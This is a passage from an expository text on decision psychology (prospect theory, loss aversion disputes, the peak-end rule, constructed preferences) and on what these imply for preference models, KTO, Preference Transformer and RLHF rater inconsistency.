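Too little noise also makes λ hard to estimate. If somebody always rejects a 50–50 bet when the prize is twice the loss and always accepts when it is three times the loss, a range of values for λ fits perfectly. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which fits prospect theory to chatbots' choices, does not interpret λ when the fitted model predicts at least 98% of the choices.

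A general reluctance to gamble can also look like loss aversion. Many studies ask people to accept or reject 50/50 bets, typically ones such as winning $20 or losing $10. If every bet risks $10, and we ignore curvature and decision weights, someone with λ = 2 needs a prize of $20 to accept. So does someone with λ = 1 who wants an extra $10 before agreeing to any bet. Varying the losses can in principle distinguish these two people, but Walasek and Stewart found in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task* that estimates of loss aversion and of general reluctance to gamble were so strongly correlated that neither was reliable.

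### Replications and the dispute over loss aversion

The patterns in the 1979 answers have held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reports on 4,098 people in 19 countries who answered 17 of the original 20 questions, with the sums adjusted to current local money. For 94% of the questions, the pooled answers again showed a significant preference for one option. Twelve of the 13 contrasts between questions also replicated. The effects were usually weaker than in 1979, and some questions replicated much less consistently than others, including one that replicated in only 15% of the countries where it was tested.

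That study does not settle how general loss aversion is, because its contrasts test other effects, such as the extra weight people give to certain outcomes and to small probabilities. A person could show all of these effects without being loss averse (λ = 1).

The argument over λ centers on an experiment that Walasek and Stewart published in 2015. They offered people 50–50 bets to win or lose money and varied the range of the amounts. In some conditions the estimated λ fell to 1, meaning no loss aversion, or below 1, meaning that gains counted more than losses. They had predicted this from a theory called *decision by sampling*, in which people judge an amount by how it ranks among others they have recently seen. A £10 loss seems larger to someone who has been seeing losses of up to £20 than to someone who has been seeing losses of up to £40.

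André and de Langhe (2020) objected that the groups faced different bets. When they estimated λ only from the bets that every group saw, the difference in λ vanished. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, conceded that comparing λ across different bets had been a mistake. But they pointed out that the groups accepted the shared bets at very different rates, which needs explaining whether or not λ differs between the groups.

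Walasek and colleagues then tested whether λ reliably measures a person's loss aversion. Using an existing set of choices, they estimated each person's λ from a random half of the gambles and again from the other half. People who ranked in the middle on the first estimate could rank anywhere on the second, from least to most loss averse. Random answering explained only part of this inconsistency. They attribute the rest to departures from prospect theory, which distort the estimate by different amounts in different sets of gambles.

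*The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* offers limited evidence on the other side. It simulated choices from known parameters, fitted the model to those choices, and recovered λ from a gambling task with what it classes as "good" accuracy, a correlation between 0.6 and 0.75. But simulated people follow the model perfectly, so the test can't detect the problem that Walasek and colleagues describe.

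People often reject bets that pay off on average, and how often they do so depends heavily on the other bets they are offered. It is much less clear that each person has a fixed λ. Attention also seems to matter. In *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018), directing people's attention to losses or to gains was enough to shift λ. Similarly, a batch of clips full of spectacular crashes might make raters more forgiving of a scrape, though none of these experiments tested that.

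### Ten thousand choice problems

Results from a few dozen gambles are consistent with many theories. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They paid each participant according to one randomly selected choice, so any choice could affect the payment.

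They did not test only formulas that somebody had already written down. They kept the skeleton of each theory and let a neural network find the best curves to put in it. For expected utility, for example, the network could choose any utility function but had to multiply it by the stated probabilities. They then relaxed the restrictions step by step and scored each theory on problems it had not been fitted to. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each theory predicted the majority choice:

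| Theory | What it can adjust | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Value of each payoff | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Value of each payoff and weight of each probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Which of a few simple curves to use for each problem | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything, including how one gamble affects the value of the other | 84.81% |

Prospect theory's probability weights improved on expected utility by less than one percentage point, and the best-fitting curve overweighted small probabilities much less than the classic studies suggest. None of 21 other published theories outperformed the learned version of prospect theory.

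Peterson and colleagues' predictions improved most when they dropped the assumption that people value each gamble separately. Letting the value of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble barely improved predictions, but letting it also depend on the payoffs in the competing gamble improved them markedly.

The *mixture of theories* model shows how loss aversion might depend on the problem. It switches between two utility functions, one loss averse and one that treats gains and losses alike, and between two weighting functions, one of which takes probabilities at face value. It handles pairs separately when one gamble is better in every respect. The highest and lowest payoffs, and how much the payoffs vary, best predict which utility function it will use. This evidence suggests that people are loss averse in some problems and not in others, which is consistent with the dispute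 over λ.

The finding raises a problem for preference models in general, because the usual choice rule starts from values u(A) and u(B) that are calculated separately. All four accounts of how people judge clips supply such values. If the worth of a gamble depends on the alternative, the worth of a clip may too. The practical loss could be small, since the whole table spans 3.4 percentage points, but that measure counts only which option the majority chose, not how large the majority was.

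*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search for compact formulas, run on 8,931 problems from the same dataset. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory. Its version of prospect theory predicted 82.4% of majority choices, against 82.33% for Peterson and colleagues' version, a difference of about six problems. The main advantage of such formulas is therefore that people can read them. The best-performing formula transforms payoffs and probabilities nonlinearly, much as prospect theory does, but then focuses on each gamble's advantages over the other.

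### Described odds and experienced odds

In all these experiments, people were given the odds in writing. But raters watching a van have to learn from what they see how often a manoeuvre ends in a collision, and people choose differently when they learn the odds that way.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave two groups the same choices between options. One group read descriptions of the odds. The other pressed buttons as often as they liked, seeing one random payoff per press, before making a single real choice. Given an 80% chance of 4 or a sure 3, 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. The difference reversed for a 10% chance of 32 or a sure 3, where 48% gambled after reading and 20% after sampling.

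In both problems, the people who sampled behaved as if the rarer outcome mattered less, whereas in prospect theory people give small probabilities too much weight. This is partly because they drew few samples. The typical participant drew about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per button, and with seven draws there is a 48% chance of never seeing an event that has a 10% probability.

A rater who sees a risky manoeuvre only once has even less to go on, with a 90% chance of missing a collision that happens one time in ten. If raters judge by what they have seen, they may approve of driving that they would reject if they read the accident statistics. The parallel isn't exact, because participants in the sampling experiment chose what to receive next, while raters judge something that has already happened. Raters may also know from ordinary life that speeding is dangerous. But weights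 estimated from described gambles are a poor guide to how people will treat rare events in clips.

### Prospect theory in the training of language models

Prospect theory has also influenced AI training. *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) introduced a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It needs only a label marking each reply as desirable or undesirable, whereas most methods learn from comparisons between two replies.

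For each labelled reply y to a prompt x, the method computes how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began:

r = log(probability of y under the current model / probability of y under the original model)

It compares r with a reference point based on the model's average drift from the original. A desirable reply scores higher the further r rises above that point, and an undesirable one scores higher the further r falls below it. The score follows an S-shaped logistic curve that flattens in both directions, like the value function in prospect theory. Training minimises the average of λ minus the score, where λ is a weight the developer can set differently for desirable and undesirable replies.

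In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO did as well as or better than methods that learn from comparisons, despite using cruder labels. They also argue that several earlier training methods contain similar curves, and suggest that these methods work partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) has since applied the idea to systems that generate images.

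The results are good evidence about training but little evidence about people. The "gain" in KTO is a change in a model's log probability, which raters never see and so cannot compare with a reference point. The raters did not choose between gambles, and λ is a software setting, not an estimate from their answers. The flattening curve could also help for a reason unrelated to psychology, because it limits how much a mislabelled reply can change the model. Testing the psychological explanation would require measuring the value functions of particular raters and checking whether a curve fitted to them trains a better model than an arbitrary curve of similar shape.

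## Preferences from memorable moments and the order of events

To judge a medical procedure or a drive across town afterwards, people have to combine many moments into one overall judgment. The partial-return account assumes that they add the moments up. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several colleagues argued that people instead rely on a few moments that stand out, especially the most intense one and the last one. Other researchers found that people also care about how an episode changes over time, such as whether it gets better or worse.

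These findings conflict with a principle that Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call *temporal monotonicity*: adding moments of misery to an episode should make it worse overall, and adding moments of pleasure should make it better. A sum over time always satisfies this principle.

### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested the principle on 32 male students. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, but he then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15 °C. For most students the warmer water still hurt, but distinctly less. Some did the short trial first and others the long one. All expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat.

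Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus another 30 seconds of pain. Anyone who wanted to minimise pain should have chosen the short trial. The students believed they would have to go through with their choice, but the experimenters then cancelled the third trial.

The students had also turned a dial during each trial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five chose it. These groups are small, but the difference suggests that people chose the long trial because of its better ending. The dial probably didn't cause the preference for the long trial, since 24 of 37 people chose that trial in a replication without the dial.

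Six of the students thought the long trial was the shorter one and nine saw no difference, so nearly half failed to notice that it was longer. But the students' choices correlated only weakly with their beliefs about the durations (0.16), and strongly with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable overall (0.80). Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people often know how long an episode lasted but don't use the information.

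### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

The *peak-end rule* is the hypothesis that people judge a past episode by how it felt at its most intense moment and how it felt at the end. In its simplest form,

remembered value = (value of the most intense moment + value of the last moment) / 2

*Duration neglect* is the related finding that the length of an episode has little effect on how people judge it afterwards.

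The van game shows how the rule can reverse a preference. Suppose one clip shows the van making three moves: one on plain road (−1), one on brick (−2), and one on brick into a roadblock (−3). A longer clip shows the same three moves followed by a mildly bad fourth, worth −1 on plain road or −2 on brick.

| Way of summarising | Three moves | With a plain-road move added | With a brick move added |
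|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −6 | −7 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −1.75 | −2 |
| Peak and end | −3 | −2 | −2.5 |

Adding a plain-road move lowers the sum of rewards by 1 and raises the remembered value by 1. Under the logistic choice rule, 27% of people should prefer the longer clip if they add up rewards, and 73% if they follow the peak-end rule. An extra move towards the destination adds no regret, so people who judge by regret should be indifferent.

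People who average the moments should also lean towards the longer clip, with 56% choosing it. The plain-road pair can therefore show that people don't add up the moments, but it is a poor test of the peak-end rule against averaging. The brick move is a better test because it improves the ending without changing the average. Averaging then predicts an even split, while the peak-end rule predicts that 62% choose the longer clip.

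When all clips have the same length, as they often do in machine-learning experiments, duration neglect can't affect preferences between them, because the sum and the average rank every pair the same way. The remaining question is whether some moments count more than others.

### Judging somebody else's episode

Evidence about people's own pain may not apply to raters in RLHF, who don't feel the crashes they watch. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study closer to the raters' situation, in which Varey and Kahneman (1992) asked people to judge a stranger's discomfort. The subjects read ratings from 0 to 10 that the stranger had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as loud drilling. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though the only difference was an extra five minutes of discomfort. An equal weighting of the highest and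 final ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments, and duration added only 3%.

The subjects had the numbers in front of them, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. They might have averaged the numbers, because 2-5-8 averages 5 and 2-5-8-4 averages 4.75. They might also have looked ahead and imagined more drilling, since a series that stops at 8 doesn't show that the drilling is over. They would then be completing a partial record with an estimate of the rest, as the bootstrapped-return account describes. This explanation fits the choices in the cold-water experiment much less well, because the students knew that each trial had ended.

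### Colonoscopy patients

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, recorded the pain of 154 people during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and of 133 people during lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients later judged the total pain of the procedure, and their judgments correlated strongly with the pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but duration had no significant effect on how patients remembered them. Kahneman and colleagues report that the doctors and nurses, who had not seen the patients' ratings, judged each patient's discomfort in much the same way.

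A patient with an easy ending may also have had an easier procedure in other respects, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor prolonged the procedure by leaving the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which hurt less than what came before. Nobody told the patients which version they were getting.

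| | Standard procedure | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered total discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Share who ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Share who returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending improved patients' memory of the procedure by about a tenth. Its effect on whether they returned is less certain, because the difference in return rates became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings.

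The trial is also a weaker test of temporal monotonicity than the cold-water experiment. The longer procedure lasted only about a minute more on average (27.6 minutes against 26.8), and average pain was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying duration by average pain gives a total of about 97 for the longer procedure and 99 for the standard one. The patients who remembered less pain may not have suffered more of it, so their ratings are weak evidence against the view that people judge an experience by adding up the pain of each moment.

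### Improving and well-spread sequences

Two memorable moments don't capture most of an episode's shape, such as whether it improves over time. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), Loewenstein and Prelec asked people to choose between hypothetical dinners. Most preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, and 80% of those who did wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when the plan included both dinners, a month apart, 57% wanted the Greek dinner first, which delayed the French dinner but made the sequence improve.

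No sum of separate values can produce both answers. Let F be the value of the French dinner and G the value of the Greek one, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights a person gives to dinners in one month and in two. Wanting the French dinner early means that w₁ is greater than w₂. Wanting the Greek dinner first means that

w₁G + w₂F > w₁F + w₂G, or (w₂ − w₁)(F − G) > 0

Since F is greater than G, w₂ must be greater than w₁, which contradicts the first answer. Because 80% and 57% add up to 137%, at least 37% of these people gave both answers.

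Loewenstein and Prelec also found that people like to spread good things out. In another question, people chose between two dinner plans for five weekends. When each plan had one French dinner and four meals at home, most people preferred to have the French dinner on the third weekend rather than the first. That preference largely disappeared when both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, presumably because the two treats would now be close together. If people valued a plan by adding up the separate values of its dinners, the lobster dinner would add the same amount to both plans and couldn't affect the choice. Similarly, in the Allais choices, a component shared by two gambles changed which one people preferred.

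Partial return weights every moment equally, so it gives the same value to a van that hits a roadblock and then finds a coin as to one that finds the coin first. Anyone who likes things to improve over time will prefer the roadblock first.

Experiments suggest that trends matter for pain too. *Combining Experiences Over Time* describes two experiments, one with heat and one with mechanical pressure, in which the intensity changed in different patterns. People's overall ratings depended mainly on the final intensity and on how the intensity changed during the second half. A preference for improvement and a preference for good endings are hard to tell apart in such data, since a sequence that improves usually ends well.

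### How much the rule adds to an average

The peak-end rule predicts people's judgments well across many experiments. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's overall evaluations. The effect of duration was close to zero. Peak and end also predicted evaluations better than the beginning, the least intense moment, the trend or the variability did.

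But Alaybek and colleagues found that the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end rule did. The peak and the end are part of the average, and an episode with a terrible peak tends to be bad throughout, so either measure can predict well mostly because it correlates with the other. In a program that learns from people's answers, the peak-end rule would be worth its extra complexity only if it predicted better than the average.

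The colonoscopy trial shows little sign of such an improvement. Patients' ratings correlated at 0.56 with their average pain, 0.44 with peak pain and 0.33 with final pain. If peak and final pain were unrelated, the best weighted combination of them would correlate with the ratings at √(0.44² + 0.33²), or 0.55. The two probably rise and fall together, which would lower this figure. So average pain alone did at least as well as the combination, even though Redelmeier and colleagues designed the trial around the peak-end rule.

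Other data fit the peak-end rule better. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports an experiment with a demanding mental task in which average, peak and final discomfort each helped to predict remembered discomfort after controlling for the other two. Total discomfort did not predict it. Together, these results are strong evidence against the idea that people add up moments, but only weak evidence that they rely on the peak and end rather than an average. Tully and Meyvis went further in *Questioning the end effect* (2016), arguing that people don't inherently give endings extra weight.

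The peak-end rule also seems to work less well for long or ordinary episodes. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes earlier research in three national samples, in which people's ratings of a whole day depended mostly on the average of its parts, weighted by duration, and little on how the day ended. It also cites evidence that peak and end lose predictive power between three and seven weeks after an event, when people rely more on general knowledge of what such events are like. This delay matters little for raters, who answer within seconds. Episode length could matter a great deal, because an agent's behaviour can last three seconds or several hours.

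### Whether a rating is a preference

Much of this evidence consists of ratings, and a person can rate one episode as less unpleasant without preferring to repeat it. Someone who answers "how painful was it?" by describing the worst moment may have taken the question to be about intensity. This objection is weaker for the colonoscopy trial, in which patients rated their total discomfort, and weakest for the cold-water experiment, in which people made a choice.

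Ratings are somewhat related to later choices. In the colonoscopy trial, 45% of the patients who ranked the procedure worst of the eight experiences came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it best. But people mostly return for medical reasons, and this comparison is not randomised, unlike the one between the two procedures.

Even the cold-water choice may depend on when the experimenter asks. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that a student who had already endured 60 seconds would choose 30 more seconds in slowly warming water over a dry towel. They regard the choice of the long trial as a mistake caused by a misleading memory. People might instead legitimately care about the memory itself, but the students did not give this as a reason for their choice. The researchers raise the same problem for medicine, where few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a better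 memory, but patients who had been through both versions of a procedure would generally choose the longer one again.

Raters who compare clips always judge in hindsight, like the student, because they watch both clips to the end before they answer. If a good ending sways them, the program will learn to produce good endings, whether or not the same raters would have chosen that behaviour while it was happening.

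### Letting a model learn the weights

Partial return assumes that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, and that every step in a clip counts equally. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) built a preference model that drops both assumptions and estimates how much each step counts. They cite Kahneman's work on memorable moments as a reason to doubt equal weights.

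Their model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It scores a segment of H steps as

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

and puts the difference between two scores into the logistic choice rule. It computes the score as follows:

1. One layer reads the segment in order and produces a summary at each step of everything up to that point.
2. A second layer turns each summary into a reward, r, which can therefore depend on what happened earlier in the clip but not on what happens later.
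3. The second layer also compares every step with every other step. From each comparison it derives shares of attention that add up to 1, and it averages these shares to get the weights, w. A step's weight can depend on the whole segment, including what happens afterwards.

The weights also add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average rather than a sum. In the van example with a plain-road move added, the rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −1. Equal weights of ¼ give the plain average, −1.75. Weights of 0, 0, ½ and ½ give −2, as the peak-end rule does. The model can match either rule, or approximate many others, depending on which weights fit people's answers.

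Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves because they expected people familiar with robotics to give cleaner answers than crowd workers. They compared pairs of three-second clips from three groups of simulated tasks: a four-legged "ant" in a maze, one- and two-legged robots that move forward, and a robot arm that lifts or moves objects. Each dataset needed between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. Like Christiano and colleagues, they also generated labels with a program that used the true reward.

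They then trained robots on each learned reward function and scored their performance. Two rival models used equal weights, but one ignored history and the other took it into account. The table shows average scores, where higher is better. A robot trained directly on the true reward scored 58.8 in the maze, 84.4 on the moving tasks and 78.6 with the arm.

| Task and source of labels | Equal weights, no history | Equal weights, with history | Preference Transformer |
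|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Maze, program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Moving forward, human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Moving forward, program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm, human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm, program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

With human labels, the Preference Transformer had the best average in every group. It also trained a one-legged robot to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. The model without history failed at this task, which requires a memory of how many rotations the robot has already done.

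The results are much weaker as evidence about people. In the maze, the Preference Transformer beat the simplest model by 29 points with human labels, but it also won by 24 points with labels from a program that only adds up rewards, so most of its advantage can't come from how people weigh moments. The evidence from the moving tasks looks more promising, because the lead was 21 points with human labels and almost nothing with the program's. But a single dataset accounts for about 18 of the 21 points, and the simplest model's results on it varied greatly from run to run.

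The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights either. The rival model that used history had a different kind of neural network, so the Preference Transformer's lead over it could come from the architecture. Kim and colleagues also compared the models by how well the robots performed, not by how well each model predicted answers it had not been trained on.

### What attention weights reveal about attention

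In two example clips from the maze, the weights rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model captures the events critical to the human decisions. But the evidence isn't enough to show that the weights reflect which moments a rater remembered.

People's answers constrain only the total score, and different combinations of weight and reward can produce the same total. The flip contributes −5 whether it has a weight of 0.5 and a reward of −10 or a weight of 0.05 and a reward of −100. The weights on the other steps would also have to change, but the model could adjust their rewards to compensate. A high weight may therefore reflect how the network happened to split the score between weight and reward. Kim and colleagues did not record their raters' eye movements, which could have provided an independent check.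 They do cite eye-tracking research in which people took longer and looked around more at important moments in video games, but those people were playing the games rather than comparing clips.

The instructions could also explain the spike at the flip. Raters were told to mark down a clip in which the ant had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the ant in the other clip. A rater who follows that rule will treat a fall as decisive whether or not they found it memorable.

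The same rule makes the disagreements between people and the program harder to interpret. In one pair, the program picked an ant that had flipped over near the goal, and the human picked an ant that was farther away but upright. The human may have given more weight to the flip because it was dramatic. But the maze's true reward depends only on reaching the goal and includes no penalty for flipping, so the human may instead have valued staying upright. A rater who looks ahead would also pick the upright ant, since an ant on its back is unlikely to get any farther.

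Showing people the same events in a different order would help to separate these explanations, because reordering them does not change the sum of the step rewards. Kim and colleagues did not do this. The closest human evidence still comes from people judging a stranger's discomfort from a row of numbers, which is very different from judging a clip of a robot. An order effect in such clips would also need careful interpretation. A van that crashes and then drives well ends in a better position than one that drives well and then crashes, so people who care only about what happens next could also prefer the first van.

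## Preferences constructed at the moment of asking

Accounts of how people judge a clip differ on how a person derives an overall worth from values, but in all of them the values exist before anybody asks. Many psychologists think instead that people often work out a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. A different question about the same options can then produce a different preference.

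### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- **P bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **$ bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, in which no bets were actually played, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

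Someone who would rather play the P bet should ask more for it. The students chose the two kinds of bet about equally often, but they usually asked more for the $ bet. The table shows the share of all responses in each category:

| | Asked more for the P bet | Asked more for the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The 42.5% are *preference reversals* of the kind Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed in every pair in which they had chosen the P bet. Students who reversed had rated their original preference just as strong as students who didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

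Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether reporting errors alone could produce these figures. They assumed that students have the same true preferences in both tasks but misreport them at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. No combination of true preferences and error rates fits the table. The closest combinations would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but students made the predicted kind about 14 times as often as the other.

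Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. This hardly matters for the P bet, which nearly always pays its prize, but it inflates the price of the $ bet. On average, students asked $3.56 more for the $ bets than they were worth, and seven cents less for the P bets. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In a second experiment, which measured both prices and choices, the size of the prize affected only what people would pay for a bet, while the size of the possible loss affected only which bet they chose. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) likewise concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* that the main cause is the overpricing of bets with a large but unlikely prize.

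Expected utility and prospect theory can't explain this pattern, because both assign each bet a single value that should determine both the choice and the price. The four accounts of how people judge clips have the same problem. If a rater would summarise a clip one way when scoring it and another way when comparing it, u(A) has no fixed value until the researcher chooses which question to ask.

### Reversals with real money

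People may not think hard about imaginary bets, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a third experiment in which 14 students played the bets and kept their winnings. Each student answered every question three times, with a reminder of the earlier answers before the last. The pricing procedure also gave students a reason to name the lowest price they would really accept. After a student named a price, a roulette wheel generated an offer, and the student sold the bet if the offer was at least that high and played it otherwise. Six students still reversed their preference every time they had chosen the P bet, and five more did so sometimes.

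The researchers then tried to talk 11 of the students out of their answers, if necessary by showing how those answers could lose them money. Suppose a student values the $ bet at 800 points and the P bet at 400, but would rather play the P bet. The student buys the $ bet for 800, swaps it for the P bet, sells that for 400, and has lost 400 points without playing either bet. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after this demonstration. Two refused to change, and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. Another student explained that the $ bet had seemed different when "it wasn't being compared with something".

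Economists were sceptical. David Grether and Charles Plott wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They added real incentives and controlled for several other possible explanations, but the reversals persisted, as Collins and James (2015) note. Incentives made reversals more common on the usual measure, although some theorists have since questioned that measure. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

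### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

Paul Slovic generalised from such findings in *The construction of preference* (1995). He argued that people build a preference when they need one, from the considerations that seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking of everything they might be asked about. A *constructed preference* still contains information. The student who asks a high price for the $ bet does like large prizes, but the price overstates how much that liking would count in a choice.

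The political scientist Philip Converse had described a more extreme case in 1964. He found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated on several issues, and many looked almost random. He concluded that the people who gave these seemingly random answers had no opinion and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes* and say people give them to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically. The van game had a CAN'T TELL button for this purpose, but many rating tasks have no such option.

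A low correlation doesn't prove that people lack opinions, since they might have changed their minds or understood a vague question differently the second time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, nevertheless argue that both problems are common in RLHF data. They grant that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another, but they worry about value judgments, such as whether a request is harmful or a political answer is neutral.

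### The same request in different words

In a *framing effect*, people respond differently to the same option depending on how it is described. For instance, their choices about a treatment depend on whether they are told its 90% survival rate or its 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for framing effects in the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent. In the first pair, one request asked how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to increase its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

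| Subject of the pair | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

One rater gave the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. Across the three pairs, 16.7% of the differences exceeded 30 points.

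Only the reactor pair seems to show a framing effect, because the first wording raised ratings by 15 points on average. The wordings of the app request produced nearly as many large differences, but in both directions, so they cancelled out. This would be expected if raters were erratic or disagreed about which request was worse. They had some reason to disagree, since one version is a question about how a researcher would find flaws "without exploiting them" and the other is a request for detailed steps. The reactor requests aren't perfectly interchangeable either, because generating more power is a more ordinary aim than ignoring alarms. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

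### Measuring inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues also used *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), in which 1,500 people from many countries scored chatbots' replies without guidelines on what makes a reply good. The researchers measured inconsistency in both datasets in three ways.

Ghafouri and colleagues first used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They chose this threshold because it is about one standard deviation of the differences in a person's scores. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The figure for PRISM is unclear, because the main text gives 136 of 683 pairs (20%) and an appendix gives 55% of a much larger set at the same level of similarity. The percentages are also hard to interpret because, if the differences in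 a person's scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of them exceed one standard deviation however consistent the person is.

Second, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the difference. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a rater could see as either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misunderstandings of the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

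These proportions apply only to inconsistent scores, since the sample excluded cases in which people repeated their score. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers had decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about generic content, such as greetings, and all 18 cases with such content counted as non-attitudes.

The third measure produced the paper's most striking results. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, and each theme with at least five requests, they computed

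inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the person's ratings

The ratio is near 0 when a person rates everything within a theme alike, and near 1 when their ratings vary as much within the theme as in a random selection. Ghafouri and colleagues take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most raters averaged below 1.

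The filter split raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a person's ratio and mean rating was −0.65. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the difference between the two halves.

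Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated a small rating project. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and labelled the request harmful or harmless by majority, with 50 as the cut-off. The abstract reports that filtering flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. These total 28, or 18.7%, so the abstract's figure seems to add the effects of two opposite filters. Removing only the inconsistent raters appears to have flipped 11.3% of labels.

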